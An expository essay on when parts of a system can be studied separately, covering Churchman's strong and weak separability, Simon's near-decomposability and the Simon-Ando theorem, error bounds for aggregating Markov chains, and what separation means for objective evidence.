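# Studying the parts of a system separately: when it keeps evidence objective and when it fails

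## What it means to treat part of a system as separate

Separability means that someone can design, study or judge one part of a system without knowing what the other parts are doing. Most organised work relies on it. A biochemist studies one enzyme, a supervisor inspects one bank, and a purchasing department looks for the cheapest way to buy steel, each assuming that everything else will stay the same. In *On Inquiring Systems*, the American philosopher C. West Churchman (1962) asked what justifies this assumption. He supposed that nobody can properly design a component before estimating what the whole system should be like, and applied this idea to science. He divided inquiry into twelve parts, from supplying staff and facilities, through collecting data, to storing and using results, and asked whether anyone could perfect one of them by itself.

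Whether observation is separable matters outside philosophy. A scientist whose finding has upset a politician might reply that the observation was still correct, and that what other people do with it is their affair. That reply is enough only if observation is separable. Ivanov, in *Customized complementary word & issue index*, describes the report as an early draft of the work behind Churchman's 1971 book *The Design of Inquiring Systems*, but its definitions are exact enough to use.

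### Systems, parts and scores

Churchman uses "system" more narrowly than most people do. A system must have alternatives and a designer with purposes who could choose among those alternatives, so the solar system does not qualify. A cook at an electric stove has alternatives in this sense because the cook wants to boil water, can turn any of four knobs, and can boil it with several settings. A system must also have at least two parts, and each part must have alternatives and purposes too.

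A measure of effectiveness ranks the alternatives. Churchman suggests building it from the probability that an alternative produces each end and the weight that the designer gives to that end, so a score always depends on the designer's purposes. The scores of the parts and the whole must also be related so that, with everything else held fixed, raising a part's score never lowers the score of the whole and, over some range, raises it.

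This isn't enough to justify improving parts one by one, because changing one part may change the ranking of another part's options.

### Strong and weak separability

In Churchman's sense, a part is strongly separable if the ranking of all its possible states stays the same whatever the other parts do. It is weakly separable if its best state stays the same, though the rest of the ranking may change.

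For example, a factory might have to choose a purchasing policy and a production schedule. The invented scores below rate the whole factory out of ten.

| Purchasing policy | Steady production | Production in batches |
|---|---|---|
| Small weekly orders | 8 | 6 |
| Bulk quarterly orders | 3 | 5 |

Weekly orders do better than bulk orders under both steady production (8 against 3) and batch production (6 against 5). The purchasing department can therefore rank its policies without knowing what the schedulers will choose, which makes purchasing strongly separable. The schedulers can't rank theirs independently, because steady production is better if purchasing orders weekly and batch production is better if it orders in bulk. Churchman calls a class of systems separable if at least one of its parts is, and completely separable only if all of them are, so this factory is separable but not completely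 separable. In practice, purchasing should decide first, and the schedulers can then plan around weekly orders.

When there are only two policies, knowing which is best determines the entire ranking. Weak separability can therefore differ from separability of the entire ranking only when there are at least three policies.

| Purchasing policy | Steady production | Production in batches |
|---|---|---|
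| Small weekly orders | 8 | 7 |
| Monthly orders | 6 | 3 |
| Bulk quarterly orders | 4 | 5 |

Weekly orders are the best policy in both columns, but the second-best policy differs between them. Purchasing can therefore ignore the factory's schedule as long as it can order weekly. If the supplier stops accepting small orders, purchasing has to find out how the factory is producing before it can choose between the two remaining policies.

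In the next factory neither kind of separability holds, for purchasing or for the schedule.

| Purchasing policy | Steady production | Production in batches |
|---|---|---|
| Small weekly orders | 8 | 3 |
| Bulk quarterly orders | 4 | 7 |

Suppose this factory already orders in bulk and produces in batches, for a score of 7. If purchasing alone switches to weekly orders, the score drops to 3. If the schedulers alone switch to steady production, it drops to 4. If each department tests its own options while the other stays put, each will honestly report that its current policy is best, and the factory will never reach the 8 it would score if both switched.

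Churchman thought that real factories look like this last one. He listed procurement, order processing, production scheduling, production control, labour, inspection, and packaging and distribution, and wrote that none of these was separable, even in the weak sense, in any production system he knew. He explained that to score purchasing, analysts need to know the demand for materials, which depends on production and sales policy; the cost of placing an order, which depends on the order department; and the cost of holding stock, which depends partly on how the firm invests its money. The "optimal" purchasing policy is therefore optimal only on the assumption that the other departments have chosen well. More generally, Churchman considered a part nonseparable if people measure its effectiveness in terms of the purposes and performance of other parts. If a firm ignores this principle when it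 redesigns production scheduling, he wrote, the new schedule works perfectly until the firm redeploys labour or changes its marketing. Production may then run worse than it did before the redesign.

Economists apply the same idea to preferences. In *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences*, Bergstrom defines separability in essentially Churchman's strong sense and gives an example of its failure. A commuter prefers a car to a bicycle if she has ten gallons of gasoline but prefers the bicycle if she has none, so her preference between the two depends on how much gasoline she has.

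A part can meet the strong definition even though studying it alone in a laboratory would give the wrong ranking. Weirich (2015), in *Separability*, points out that someone tasting pepper alone may prefer less of it, yet prefer two dashes to one on both a carrot salad and a beet salad. The ranking is the same for both salads, so pepper is strongly separable by Churchman's definition over that range of dishes, but a cook who tested pepper off a spoon would get the ranking backwards. The spoon test takes the pepper out of the dish, whereas Churchman's definition leaves it in and varies the rest. Weirich therefore sets a stricter condition, under which studying a part alone is justified only if the ranking of the part by itself agrees with the ranking of the wholes that contain it, whatever the other parts are.

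### When the parts simply add up

Two men digging a trench are Churchman's example of a separable system. The earth that one man shifts adds to the earth that the other shifts, and neither has to know how his colleague is getting on. (This does assume that neither of them throws his earth into the other's half.)

The mathematics is short. Let T(x, y) be the effectiveness of the system, where one part controls x, the other controls y, and both are positive. Suppose that the rate at which T changes with x depends on x only, and the rate at which it changes with y depends on y only. Then T has the form

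T(x, y) = A(x) + B(y),

and both parts are strongly separable. To see why, compare two settings of x while y stays the same:

T(x₁, y) − T(x₂, y) = A(x₁) − A(x₂).

B(y) has cancelled. Whichever setting of x is better for one value of y is better for every value, and by the same margin.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Let T(x, y) = xy, again with x and y positive. The rate at which T grows with x is now y, so the condition fails. The ranking of x values still doesn't depend on y, because x₁y is greater than x₂y exactly when x₁ is greater than x₂. (A negative y would reverse the ranking.) But the size of the gain does depend on y. Raising x from 2 to 3 adds 1 to T when y is 1, and 10 when y is 10. Someone can therefore choose between values of x without knowing y, but needs to know y to decide how much to pay for a better x.

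The product is an easy case, since taking logarithms turns xy into ln x + ln y, which is additive and ranks everything in the same order. Bergstrom also gives a function that no rescaling can make additive: T = x + y + xy². For amounts of zero or more, raising either x or y always raises T, so both parts are strongly separable. Now compare some values. T(1, 1) and T(3, 0) are both 3, and T(3, 2) and T(8, 1) are both 17. If some rescaled version of T had the additive form, these ties would mean that

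A(1) + B(1) = A(3) + B(0), and A(3) + B(2) = A(8) + B(1).

Adding the two equations and cancelling gives A(1) + B(2) = A(8) + B(0), so (1, 2) and (8, 0) would also have to tie. They score 7 and 8, so the score is not additive. Choosing one part at a time therefore requires much less than additivity.

According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, separability is equivalent to decentralisation. Bergstrom's notes illustrate this with a shopper called Sarah, whose ranking of clothes does not depend on what else she buys. Once she knows how much she can spend on clothes, she can pick the best ones by looking at clothes prices alone. She needs to think about everything else only when deciding how much to spend on clothes.

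Checking a firm's departments one at a time doesn't check the trade-offs between them, because each part of a system can be separable when a pair of parts is not. Suppose T = xz + y, where x, y and z are all positive. Increasing any one of them always raises T, so each is strongly separable. Now let x and y share a budget that will buy either x = 2 and y = 1 or x = 1 and y = 3. When z is 1, the second purchase gives the higher T, 4 rather than 3. When z is 3, the first does, 7 rather than 6. The better purchase depends on z, so x and y are not separable as a pair. Bergstrom reports the general result, which goes back to the economist Gerard Debreu. With three or more goods that matter, preferences have an additive form exactly when every group of goods is separable, not just every single good.

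### Separating for the time being

Few systems are as separable as a trench, and a researcher who waited for proof of separability would seldom get started. Churchman says that people usually treat some parts as "virtually separated", study or run them on that basis, and rejoin them to the system when the separation is no longer feasible. He compares this with management by exception, in which a manager leaves a department alone until something goes wrong. He thought much of academic research and a large part of research in business and government worked this way.

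A small part of a system can have a fairly specific objective, which makes it easier to control. The people in charge of it can properly evaluate each alternative. They hope that if every part does reasonably well, the whole will too. Churchman's examples include mechanics, which began with the motion of one body and went on to many bodies and to fields, and statistical quality control, in which an inspector charts measurements from one stage of production and looks for a cause only when the measurements indicate a problem. The economist Alfred Marshall compared the same habit to using a pound for stray animals, in which he put "those disturbing causes, whose wanderings happen to be inconvenient", according to the entry on *ceteris paribus* ("other things the same") in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008).

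Someone can adopt virtual separation and still grant that separability may never occur in a pure or permanent form. Virtual separation is a rule about how to proceed, and a rule can be sensible even when the assumption behind it is false. A gardener who knows the earth is round can still lay out a lawn as though it were flat, because the error is small over the size of a lawn. Virtual separation similarly needs the error to stay small, and it also needs a way to detect when the error has grown too large.

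Under the second requirement, as Churchman describes it, each part has its own decision rules, which depend only on that part's earlier states. The same information is enough to tell whether the part is in a satisfactory state. When it is not, another rule changes the system until the part is satisfactory again. According to the policy, at least one arrangement of this kind is superior to any other way of running the system. Churchman described the policy in order to attack it, arguing that nobody can recognise a badly working part without some idea of the whole.

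### What a separation has to preserve

Arguments about separation often go wrong because "separation works" can mean that the part still behaves as described, that the choice made for it is still right, or that the evidence about it is still objective. One of these can be true when another is false.

If a pump in a chemical plant delivers the same flow whatever the rest of the plant does, an engineer can describe it correctly on a test bench. The pump is independent in the sense used by A. D. Hall and R. E. Fagen, two systems theorists whose work Churchman discusses: a change in the part depends on that part alone. Churchman, however, was asking how a designer decides what counts as a part and how to evaluate it. A correct description of the pump does not answer that, because whether the plant needs a high flow depends on the tank downstream. A designer can also make the right choice but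 misjudge how much it contributes, as happens when T = xy and the designer chooses x while ignoring y.

Whether a part is independent and whether the evidence about it is honest are separate questions. Suppose the engineer who recommended the pump also tests it, and reads a doubtful gauge generously. The report is then wrong, even if the pump is fully independent of the rest of the plant. Another engineer might test the same pump scrupulously and learn only that it meets a target the plant should never have set.

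Physicists also call a quantum system nonseparable when the states of its parts do not determine the state of the whole, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Holism and Nonseparability in Physics* explains. This claim about the nature of physical states has no bearing on whether a purchasing department can choose its own policy.

Evidence is objective, as the term is used here, when the wishes, expectations and hidden influences acting on whoever produces it have not distorted it. This definition follows Churchman, who wanted to be reasonably sure that neither an investigator's feelings nor some unknown outside influence had distorted the evidence. He traced the idea to John Locke, for whom an objective observer adds nothing of his own to a sensation. No observer can literally do this, since everyone brings something to what they sense, so Churchman ruled out only "unwarranted" additions.

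Philosophers also use "objectivity" in several other senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* covers faithfulness to the facts, freedom from value judgements, and the practices of scientific communities. It also discusses Heather Douglas, who argues that the various senses have no common core. The sense needed here is closest to what the encyclopedia calls freedom from personal biases. In a randomised medical trial, for example, chance decides who receives which treatment, so a researcher cannot steer the healthiest patients towards a favourite therapy.

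It is harder to say whether a faulty instrument makes evidence less objective. Inkeri Koskinen, whose account the same entry describes, thinks it doesn't, because people discard the results when equipment breaks and speak of objectivity only when the risk comes from human failings. Churchman (1966), in *Hegelian Inquiring System*, also required that instruments not distort the inputs. Koskinen's narrower view suits the present question better, since a broken gauge can mislead people about a system of any size, whereas the worry about large systems is mainly about people. Churchman's later paper argued that agreement among observers is only a convention unless somebody observes the observers. If he was right, closing a part off from outsiders is not an obvious way to keep the evidence about it objective.

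### Four views and four disputes

Nearly everyone agrees that the parts of real systems influence one another, but people disagree about what to do about it. One view, which owes most to Herbert Simon's idea of nearly decomposable systems, is that many systems consist of groups of parts with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups, and that people can study such groups alone. Churchman holds that nobody can judge a part without an idea of the whole. Others regard separation as a fallible method whose errors are predictable enough to look for. A fourth view, that of the builder, is that people seldom find separable parts and have to make them by deciding in advance what may pass from one part to another.

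These views differ on four questions. Can someone who sees only the part tell that it has gone wrong, and locate the fault? Does a wider view make evidence less objective, as Churchman said most researchers believe? Do findings about an isolated part still hold once the part is back in the whole? And is checking each piece of an AI system separately enough to check the whole system?

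## The view that weakly linked parts can be studied alone

In 1962, the same year as Churchman's draft, Herbert Simon gave scientists a reason to keep studying parts separately. He argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* that although the parts of a complex system interact, most of the interaction takes place within groups of parts. In such nearly decomposable systems, researchers can study each group alone for a while and then treat it as a single unit.

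### The safe and the watchmakers

Simon used a safe to show how much work studying parts separately can save. Its lock has ten dials with a hundred settings each, which makes 100¹⁰ combinations, and someone guessing blindly would try about half of them, or 50 billion billion. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the guesser can solve one dial at a time, in about 10 × 50 = 500 tries. In both safes, each dial's correct setting is the same whatever the other nine show, but the click lets the guesser test each dial separately.

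Simon also argued that the world should contain many systems that can be separated into parts. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who build watches of about 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by customers' telephone calls. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and makes a watch from ten of the larger units, so when the telephone rings he loses only the unit he is working on. With a 1% chance of interruption for each part added, Simon estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch. (An exact count of the parts each man handles gives about 2,000, which still supports the argument.) Simon concluded that complex things made from stable pieces are common because they have had time to evolve.

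The parable does not show that the links between Hora's units are weak when the watch is running, only that the units hold together on the workbench. In a running watch, one jammed unit stops all the others.

### Heat in a building

Simon proposed that each group in a nearly decomposable system behaves, in the short run, approximately as if the others were not there. In the long run, he said, each group depends on the others "in only an aggregate way", meaning through their totals or averages rather than their inner details.

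Simon's example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. Well-insulated walls divide it into rooms, and flimsy partitions divide the rooms into cubicles. His figure shows three rooms, A, B and C, with eight cubicles in all. Each pair of adjoining cubicles has a coefficient, the rate at which heat flows between them per degree of temperature difference.

| Adjoining cubicles | Coefficient |
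|---|---|
| In the same room: A1–A2, A2–A3, B1–B2, C1–C2, C2–C3 | 100 |
| Through a room wall: A1–B1, A3–B2, B1–C1, B2–C3 | 2 |
| Through a room wall: A2–B1, A2–B2, B1–C2, B2–C2 | 1 |

Simon did not work out how fast the temperatures even out, but the coefficients determine this if all the cubicles have the same heat capacity. With that capacity set to 1, the temperature θᵢ of cubicle i changes at the rate

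dθᵢ/dt = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ(θⱼ − θᵢ),

where rᵢⱼ is the coefficient for cubicles i and j. Consider room A with its outer links ignored. The difference between the end cubicles, A1 and A3, decays at a rate of 100, and the difference between A2 and the average of the two ends decays at 300. In room B, the difference between the two cubicles decays at 200. Putting the links through the walls back in changes these rates by only a few units.

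The rooms even out much more slowly. The coefficients between A and B add up to 6, and so do those between B and C. Room A has three cubicles to warm or cool, so its average changes at a rate of 6/3 = 2 per degree of difference from B, while B, with two cubicles, changes at a rate of 3 per degree of difference from each neighbour. If A, B and C now stand for the average temperatures of the rooms,

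dA/dt = 2(B − A)

dB/dt = 3(A − B) + 3(C − B)

dC/dt = 2(B − C).

Subtracting the third equation from the first shows that the difference between A and C decays at a rate of 2. The difference between B and the average of A and C decays at a rate of 8.

Suppose the rooms start at average temperatures of 30, 20 and 10 degrees, the two ends of room A start 12 degrees apart, and one unit of time is two days. After two and a half hours, the ends of room A are within a tenth of a degree of each other, but rooms A and C are still 18 degrees apart. That gap takes three days to shrink to one degree, and for almost all of that time one thermometer in each room is enough.

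Simon's coefficients favour his view more than most would. Every cubicle in A has links to B that total 2, and every cubicle in B has links to each neighbouring room that total 3. Because of this regularity, the three equations for the averages hold exactly from the start. In a less regular building they would hold only approximately, and anyone relying on three thermometers would need to know how large the error could get.

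### The theorem and the size of its error

Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, had already proved a general result, now known as the Simon-Ando theorem. It applies to linear systems, in which each variable is a weighted sum of the variables one step earlier. Yu, Delvenne and colleagues (2020), in *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks*, set it out for a Markov chain, which is a system that jumps at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on the state it is in now. Let x₁(t) and x₂(t) list the probabilities of being in each state of group 1 and group 2 at time t. Then

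x₁(t+1) = x₁(t)P₁₁ + x₂(t)P₂₁

x₂(t+1) = x₁(t)P₁₂ + x₂(t)P₂₂.

The matrices P₁₁ and P₂₂ contain the links inside the groups, and P₁₂ and P₂₁ the links between them. Choose any standard of accuracy η, however strict, as long as it is greater than zero. There is then a strength of linkage δ, also greater than zero, and a time t*, such that three things are true whenever the whole matrix is within δ of one with no links between the groups:

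- Until t*, each group stays within η of the path it would follow if nothing arrived from the other group.
- At all times, the total probability in each group stays within η of the path given by a two-by-two matrix, which has one variable per group.
- After t*, the proportions inside each group are fixed to within η, so anyone who knows a group's total can work out the rest.

*Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) describes the two stages by raising the matrix to higher and higher powers. After a fairly small number of steps, the rows within each diagonal block become nearly identical, so where the chain started within its group has almost no effect on the probabilities of its current state. The effect of which group it started in takes many more steps to fade.

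Fisher and Ando (1962), in *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems*, saw this as a defence of academic specialisation. Each discipline takes as given the variables that another discipline studies, and its results might be worthless if the neglected influences were strong. If those influences are weak enough, research within one discipline can still be sound, even though the subjects of different disciplines affect one another. Fisher and Ando noted that some degree of weakness is enough for any standard of accuracy short of perfection, but that a stricter standard requires weaker links.

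This does not guarantee that the links in a particular economy or building are that weak. Yu and colleagues also note that δ may depend on every entry in the blocks P₁₁ and P₂₂. The theorem in its original form can therefore justify studying one group alone only for someone who already knows how all the groups work. This is a problem for the view, because its appeal is that nobody has to know everything.

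Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, worked out what the error depends on, including the maximum degree of coupling, ε. *Reduction of Markov Chains using a Value-of-Information-Based Approach* (2019) explains that ε is found by adding up each state's probabilities of jumping into any other group in one step and taking the largest total. If the chain's highest chance of leaving its group in one step is 1%, ε is 0.01. Courtois also gave a procedure for computing estimates in ε², which is 0.0001 for that chain.

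The error also depends on two internal properties of the groups, which Courtois called conditioning and indecomposability. Conditioning describes how far a group's own equilibrium moves when its internal links change slightly, and indecomposability describes how far the group is from splitting into smaller groups.

A small ε is not enough, as a change to Simon's building shows. If a well-insulated partition replaces the flimsy one between A2 and A3, the coefficient between them drops from 100 to 1, while the links between rooms stay as weak as before. But A3 now has a coefficient of 1 with the rest of room A and 2 with B2, so its temperature follows room B's more closely than that of the rest of room A. A single thermometer reading therefore no longer represents the whole of room A.

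### When the weak links decide the outcome

Suppose that two towns exchange residents, and that nobody is born, dies or moves anywhere else. Each year 0.001 of the people in the first town move to the second, and 0.003 of those in the second move to the first. If s is the first town's share of the combined population, the towns settle when the flows balance:

0.001s = 0.003(1 − s), so s = 0.75.

The first town ends up with 75% of the people and the second with 25%. If the rates were a hundred times larger, 0.1 and 0.3, the final shares would be the same, because they depend only on the ratio of the two rates. A weaker link only makes the towns take longer to reach those shares. Starting from equal populations, the first town would have 51% of the people after ten years at the low rates and almost 75% at the high ones.

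A researcher could know everything about life within each town and still be unable to work out that the first town's final share is 75%. A researcher who ignored the links because they were so small would predict that equal towns stay equal forever. Even a small error about the links can change the result substantially. If the rate out of the first town is 0.002 rather than 0.001, its final share is 60%.

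Slow change also makes such systems look settled before they are. When the towns have equal populations, the first town's share rises by a tenth of a percentage point a year. A local statistician might reasonably call that stable, but the share still has 25 points to rise. The same difficulty limits a bound on long-run behaviour in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024), which measures how nearly stationary an approximate answer is. The distance from that answer to the true long-run distribution can be larger or smaller than this measure. Mathematicians call a system metastable when it seems settled for a long time before moving on. *Stochastic Complementation of Quantum Channels* (2026) includes a bound on the short-run behaviour of nearly separate groups that can be used to calculate when this period begins and ends. During it, the proportions inside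 each group have nearly reached equilibrium, but the split between groups has not.

The example of the towns is consistent with Simon's view. His second proposition allows for long-run influence through aggregates, and the equation for s is the kind of aggregate model he had in mind. It needs only one variable for the two towns because their shares must add up to one. But the example limits what it can mean to study weakly linked parts alone. Someone must also study the links, and because they are small, an error that seems negligible compared with the activity inside a town may be large compared with the links.

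### How many systems are nearly decomposable

Simon admitted that near-decomposability is a strong condition and describes "vanishingly few systems out of all those that are thinkable". He didn't think this mattered much, because the systems found in nature aren't a random sample of the thinkable ones. Chemistry is his best evidence. The covalent bonds that hold a molecule together typically have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, compared with about 10 for the hydrogen bonds that often link one molecule to another. A chemist can set the cutoff anywhere between those energies and still identify the same molecules.

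Economies are a harder case. Simon thought that the price of a commodity depends mainly on a few other commodities and on some broad averages, such as the general price level. He made an exception for consumption, which has strong links to most other parts of the economy, but said that this required only a slight change to the idea of decomposability. This seems optimistic, because a cut in household spending affects food, clothing, transport and housing at once, and a study of any one of these industries alone leaves out that strong link.

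Yang (2025), in *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture*, looked for Simon's structure in data on 139 industries in the Chinese province of Guangdong. The data show how much of one industry's product another needs per unit of its own output. Yang sorted these amounts into five bands, divided at 0.3, 0.19, 0.1 and 0.06. The strongest band joins 41 of the industries into twelve groups, and the weaker bands join these groups and the remaining industries into larger ones. Yang then calculated the effect of a 10% rise in farm prices. Prices rise by an average of 4.47% within the first group, which has seven industries including farming. The average falls to 2.51% in the next larger group and 0.124% in the one after that, where the effect dies out. Only 18 of the 139 industries, including farming, pay or charge noticeably more.

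This result depends too much on the method to be a striking success for Simon. Yang chose the bands by trial and error, stopping when the result gave satisfactory insight. The bands have no gap between them like the one in chemistry, so coefficients of 0.31 and 0.29 fall on different levels. The method also passes a price rise outwards only as a group average. If an industry needs 0.05 units of farm products for each unit of output, the 10% rise would directly increase its price by 0.5%. That is five times the change at which Yang stops counting, but the method leaves it out because the link belongs to the weakest band. The network contains only industries, so it omits the consumption links that worried Simon.

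Simon saw a deeper problem with examples of this sort. Important systems that are not nearly decomposable might largely escape people's observation and understanding, because following them would take more memory and calculation than anyone has. If scientists can follow only nearly decomposable systems, most well-understood systems will be of that kind. Simon did not try to settle whether people understand the world because it has this structure, or see the structure because they miss everything else. He offered the watchmakers as a reason to believe the first explanation was at least half the truth.

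### Small links with large effects

Paul Cilliers, a philosopher at the University of Stellenbosch, admired Simon's paper and introduced a reprint of it. He agreed that complex systems need hierarchies, but thought it "a little optimistic" to assume that the links cutting across a hierarchy matter less than those within it. These links are nonlinear, he wrote, so their effects are hard to predict in general. Cilliers (2001), in *Boundaries, hierarchies and networks in complex systems*, adds that real hierarchies run into one another rather than nesting neatly, sometimes so much that it is hard to tell which parts are subordinate to which. He suggested thinking of complex systems as both decomposable and non-decomposable.

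The objection is serious because the Simon-Ando theorem relies on linearity. In a linear system, halving an influence halves its effect, so a weak enough link must have a small effect over any fixed period. In a nonlinear system, a weak link can have a large effect. For example, suppose a server can answer 100 requests a second and normally receives 95. If another department's software starts sending it four more a second, nobody notices, and someone who measured the link then would conclude that it was harmless. But if the software sends ten more, unanswered requests pile up, and users' programs give up waiting and send them again. These repeated requests may keep the server overloaded long after the extra ten have stopped, which engineers call a retry storm.

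In the 1996 edition of his book *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon added a discussion of chaos, in which small differences at the start lead to large ones later. But he kept his view of near-decomposability unchanged, as the blog post *Simon on complexity* points out.

His defenders can answer in part by citing *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale* (Fisher, 1963), which obtained similar results for one class of nonlinear economic systems. More generally, nonlinearity within groups is not a problem if the effect of each group's starting state dies out exponentially fast when the group is left alone, and the system as a whole changes slowly enough by comparison. The overloaded server does not meet these conditions, because the ten extra requests still affect it after they have gone. Cilliers is therefore right that weak links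 alone do not guarantee near decomposability in a nonlinear system, but some nonlinear systems may still be nearly decomposable.

An electrical example supports both sides. Yu and colleagues simulated a standard test network of three identical power grids with a few connections between them, in which the voltage angles follow nonlinear equations. When they replaced one grid with a single point, the rest of the network behaved much as before. The results were badly wrong when they instead cut the network arbitrarily into two pieces and replaced one of those. However, they identified the three grids using a linear approximation, which is equivalent to the full equations only when the whole network is close to being in step. The approximation would not hold for a large disturbance of the kind that worried Cilliers.

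Such a disturbance may be predictable. Majumdar, Salamati and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Metastable Dynamics*, studied systems such as servers prone to retry storms. Engineers would normally have to simulate many long runs of these systems and might still miss the rare failures. The paper's method anticipated the onset of metastable behaviour from about 10% of the total simulation time, but it does this by learning from the behaviour of the whole system, not by inspecting the parts one at a time.

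### Measuring what separation leaves out

The best defence of Simon's view is to calculate the error instead of assuming that it is small, and mathematicians have recently made this easier. Hu, Taylor and Zhang (2026), in *Harmonic-Mean Aggregation of Continuous-Time Markov Chains with Reachability Error Bounds*, start by asking how a single state should behave when it replaces a group of states that behave differently from one another. This problem is not visible in Simon's example of a regular building.

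In their example, the system leaves one state at a rate of 2 and another at a rate of 8, so it waits an average of 1/2 in the first and 1/8 in the second. These waits average 5/16, which gives the merged state a rate of 16/5, or 3.2, whereas averaging the rates would give 5. The merged model still gives some wrong results. The system eventually reaches its goal with probability 87.5% from the first state and 75% from the second, but the merged model gives 83.3% for both. Hu and colleagues derived a limit on such errors for any period of time and checked the proof with the program Lean. Computing the limit requires the rates inside every group, but not a solution to the full model.

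Weak links do not necessarily improve the guarantees on error. *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain* (2025) states that one general bound on the error from grouping states cannot be tightened for nearly decomposable chains, because some of them reach it exactly. Not all bounds stay useful over long periods, either. *Wasserstein error bounds for aggregations of continuous-time Markov chains* (2025) gives a class of chains, those with the same pattern of moves everywhere, for which the bounds do not explode with time, and a more realistic example that shows the bounds' limitations.

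Engineers can also keep the parts separate and pass information about the links between them. *Subsystem Structure as an Inferential Resource for Coupled Engineered Systems* (2026) describes estimating the state of each part of a mechanical system separately, then using the estimated force at the boundary, along with its uncertainty, in the calculation for the neighbouring part. Each round of calculation has to subtract the uncertainty already taken into account, because otherwise the same uncertainty would be counted again each time it passed between the two parts.

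Yu and colleagues came closest to a test that can be applied to one group without knowing the rest. Their measure, severability, is the average of two numbers between 0 and 1, retention and mixing. Retention is the probability that a random walker starting in the group has not left by time t. Mixing measures how little the position of a walker that has stayed depends on where in the group it started. If severability at time t is σ, ignoring the group's effect on its surroundings before t introduces an error of the order of 1 − σ, as does treating the group as a single state after t.

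Both towns pass this test easily. Suppose people move around so much within each town that mixing is practically complete after ten years. Retention is then 0.999¹⁰, or 99%, in the first town and 0.997¹⁰, or 97%, in the second, which gives severabilities of about 0.995 and 0.985. But severability depends only on the links that start inside a group, not on those that come in from outside. The first town's severability would still be about 0.995 if nobody moved there from the second, even though it would then slowly empty instead of ending up with three quarters of the population.

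## The view that no part can be judged without an idea of the whole

Simon's case for studying groups separately concerns how the parts of a system behave. Churchman's complaint would stand even if Simon were right, because someone can describe a part correctly, like the pump on its test bench, without knowing whether it is working well.

### Two principles for running a system

Churchman broke virtual separation down into six conditions to show which ones he rejected. He called a part stable when it is in a satisfactory state.

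| Condition | Separability principle | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Each part has decision rules. | The same |
| (b) | How people apply those rules depends only on the earlier states of the parts. | It depends on the state of the whole system. |
| (c) | A part's own earlier state determines whether it is stable. | The earlier states of the part and the whole system determine this together. |
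| (d) | A further rule can turn an unstable part into a stable one. | The same |
| (e) | The system changes in this way as soon as a part becomes unstable. | The same |
| (f) | At least one set of rules meeting (a) to (e) serves the system's objectives better than any other way of running it. | At least one set meeting the revised conditions does so. |

Churchman objected to using only a part's own record to decide whether that part needs attention, though he had no objection to dividing a system into parts or trying to control each of them.

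Statistical quality control follows the separability principle. Suppose an inspector weighs bags of flour from a filling machine and leaves the machine alone as long as the bags weigh between 995 and 1,005 grams. If the firm has just promised a supermarket half-kilogram bags, a machine that puts exactly a kilogram in every bag is filling them to the wrong weight, but the inspector's chart will still look perfect.

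### What purchasing needs from other departments

The replacement principle rests on Churchman's rule that a part is nonseparable if scoring it depends on other parts, as scoring purchasing does. The standard formula for order sizes makes the dependence exact. If a factory uses D units of material a year, each order costs S to place, and each unit costs H to keep in stock for a year, then ordering Q units at a time costs

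DS/Q + HQ/2

a year. This is lowest when Q = √(2DS/H).

Suppose the factory uses 10,000 units a year, placing an order costs $50, and holding a unit in stock for a year costs $4. Purchasing should order 500 units at a time, at a yearly cost of $2,000. The finance department then finds a more profitable use for the firm's cash, which raises the cost of holding a unit to $16. The best order size drops to 250. If purchasing keeps ordering 500, the yearly cost is $5,000 instead of $4,000, although nothing has changed inside the purchasing department.

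Churchman argued that the three numbers purchasing uses to set its order size are right only if the policies behind them are. This answers the objection, which a defender of separate departments could raise, that purchasing needs only those numbers and not an idea of the whole firm. If an order costs $50 because four managers have to sign it, and a sensible procedure would cost $12.50, then 500 was the best order size only for a badly run firm. With the better procedure, the best size would have been 250, even at the old storage cost.

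The rule is too strong, though. It would make x nonseparable in the earlier example, T = xy, even though the ranking of x values never changes there. If analysts need to know about other parts to score one part, they have reason to suspect that it is nonseparable. To prove it, they also have to show that the ranking of the part's options changes, as it does for order sizes.

### Research as a system of twelve parts

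Churchman then asked whether research is any different from purchasing. His twelve parts of research are to:

1. provide people and facilities;
2. choose the objective;
3. build a model of the problem;
4. work out the model's logical consequences;
5. decide what data the problem requires;
6. decide how to collect them;
7. collect them;
8. send them to a central point;
9. analyse them;
10. produce results;
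11. store the results and send them out on request;
12. decide when to use stored results, and how.

In these terms, rationalists hold that Part 4 is separable and empiricists hold that Part 7 is. Churchman thought such claims were the essence of positivism. His definition is unusual, since positivism is better known for the doctrine that factual claims are meaningful only if observation can test them. A positivist in his sense admits that observers make mistakes but denies that they need to know how other people will hear about their observations or use them. The scientist who tells an angry politician that the observation was still correct relies on this view.

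Some of the other parts are plainly not separable. The best way to store results depends on who will want them and why. For example, a doctor whose patient is waiting needs a different library from a historian who has a year to spend. Churchman also doubted that anyone could design how science is funded without considering the rest of the system, because the projects that win large grants may not be the ones that science most needs. But his main target was Part 7, the collection of data.

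### Two kinds of observer

In Churchman's reconstruction of Locke, an observer reaches objectivity by breaking sensations down into simpler ones. When he sees a yellow square, he separates the yellow from the square. He can't break the yellow down any further, so he accepts it as objective. He breaks the square down into extension and comparison. He also accepts as objective anything he can build from the simplest sensations. Later empiricists built knowledge from the reports on which observers agree most. On both views, a report that passes the test needs no further examination.

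E. A. Singer, an American philosopher who had taught Churchman, proposed almost the opposite. If all the observers report that something is green, Singer has them choose between light green, plain green and dark green. If they still agree, they keep dividing the answer until they disagree. Then they try to explain the disagreement, partly by differences in the conditions and partly by random variation. If these don't fully explain it, they look for a new theory. For Singer, a report counts as a fact only when it belongs to a set of differing reports that a theory has reconciled.

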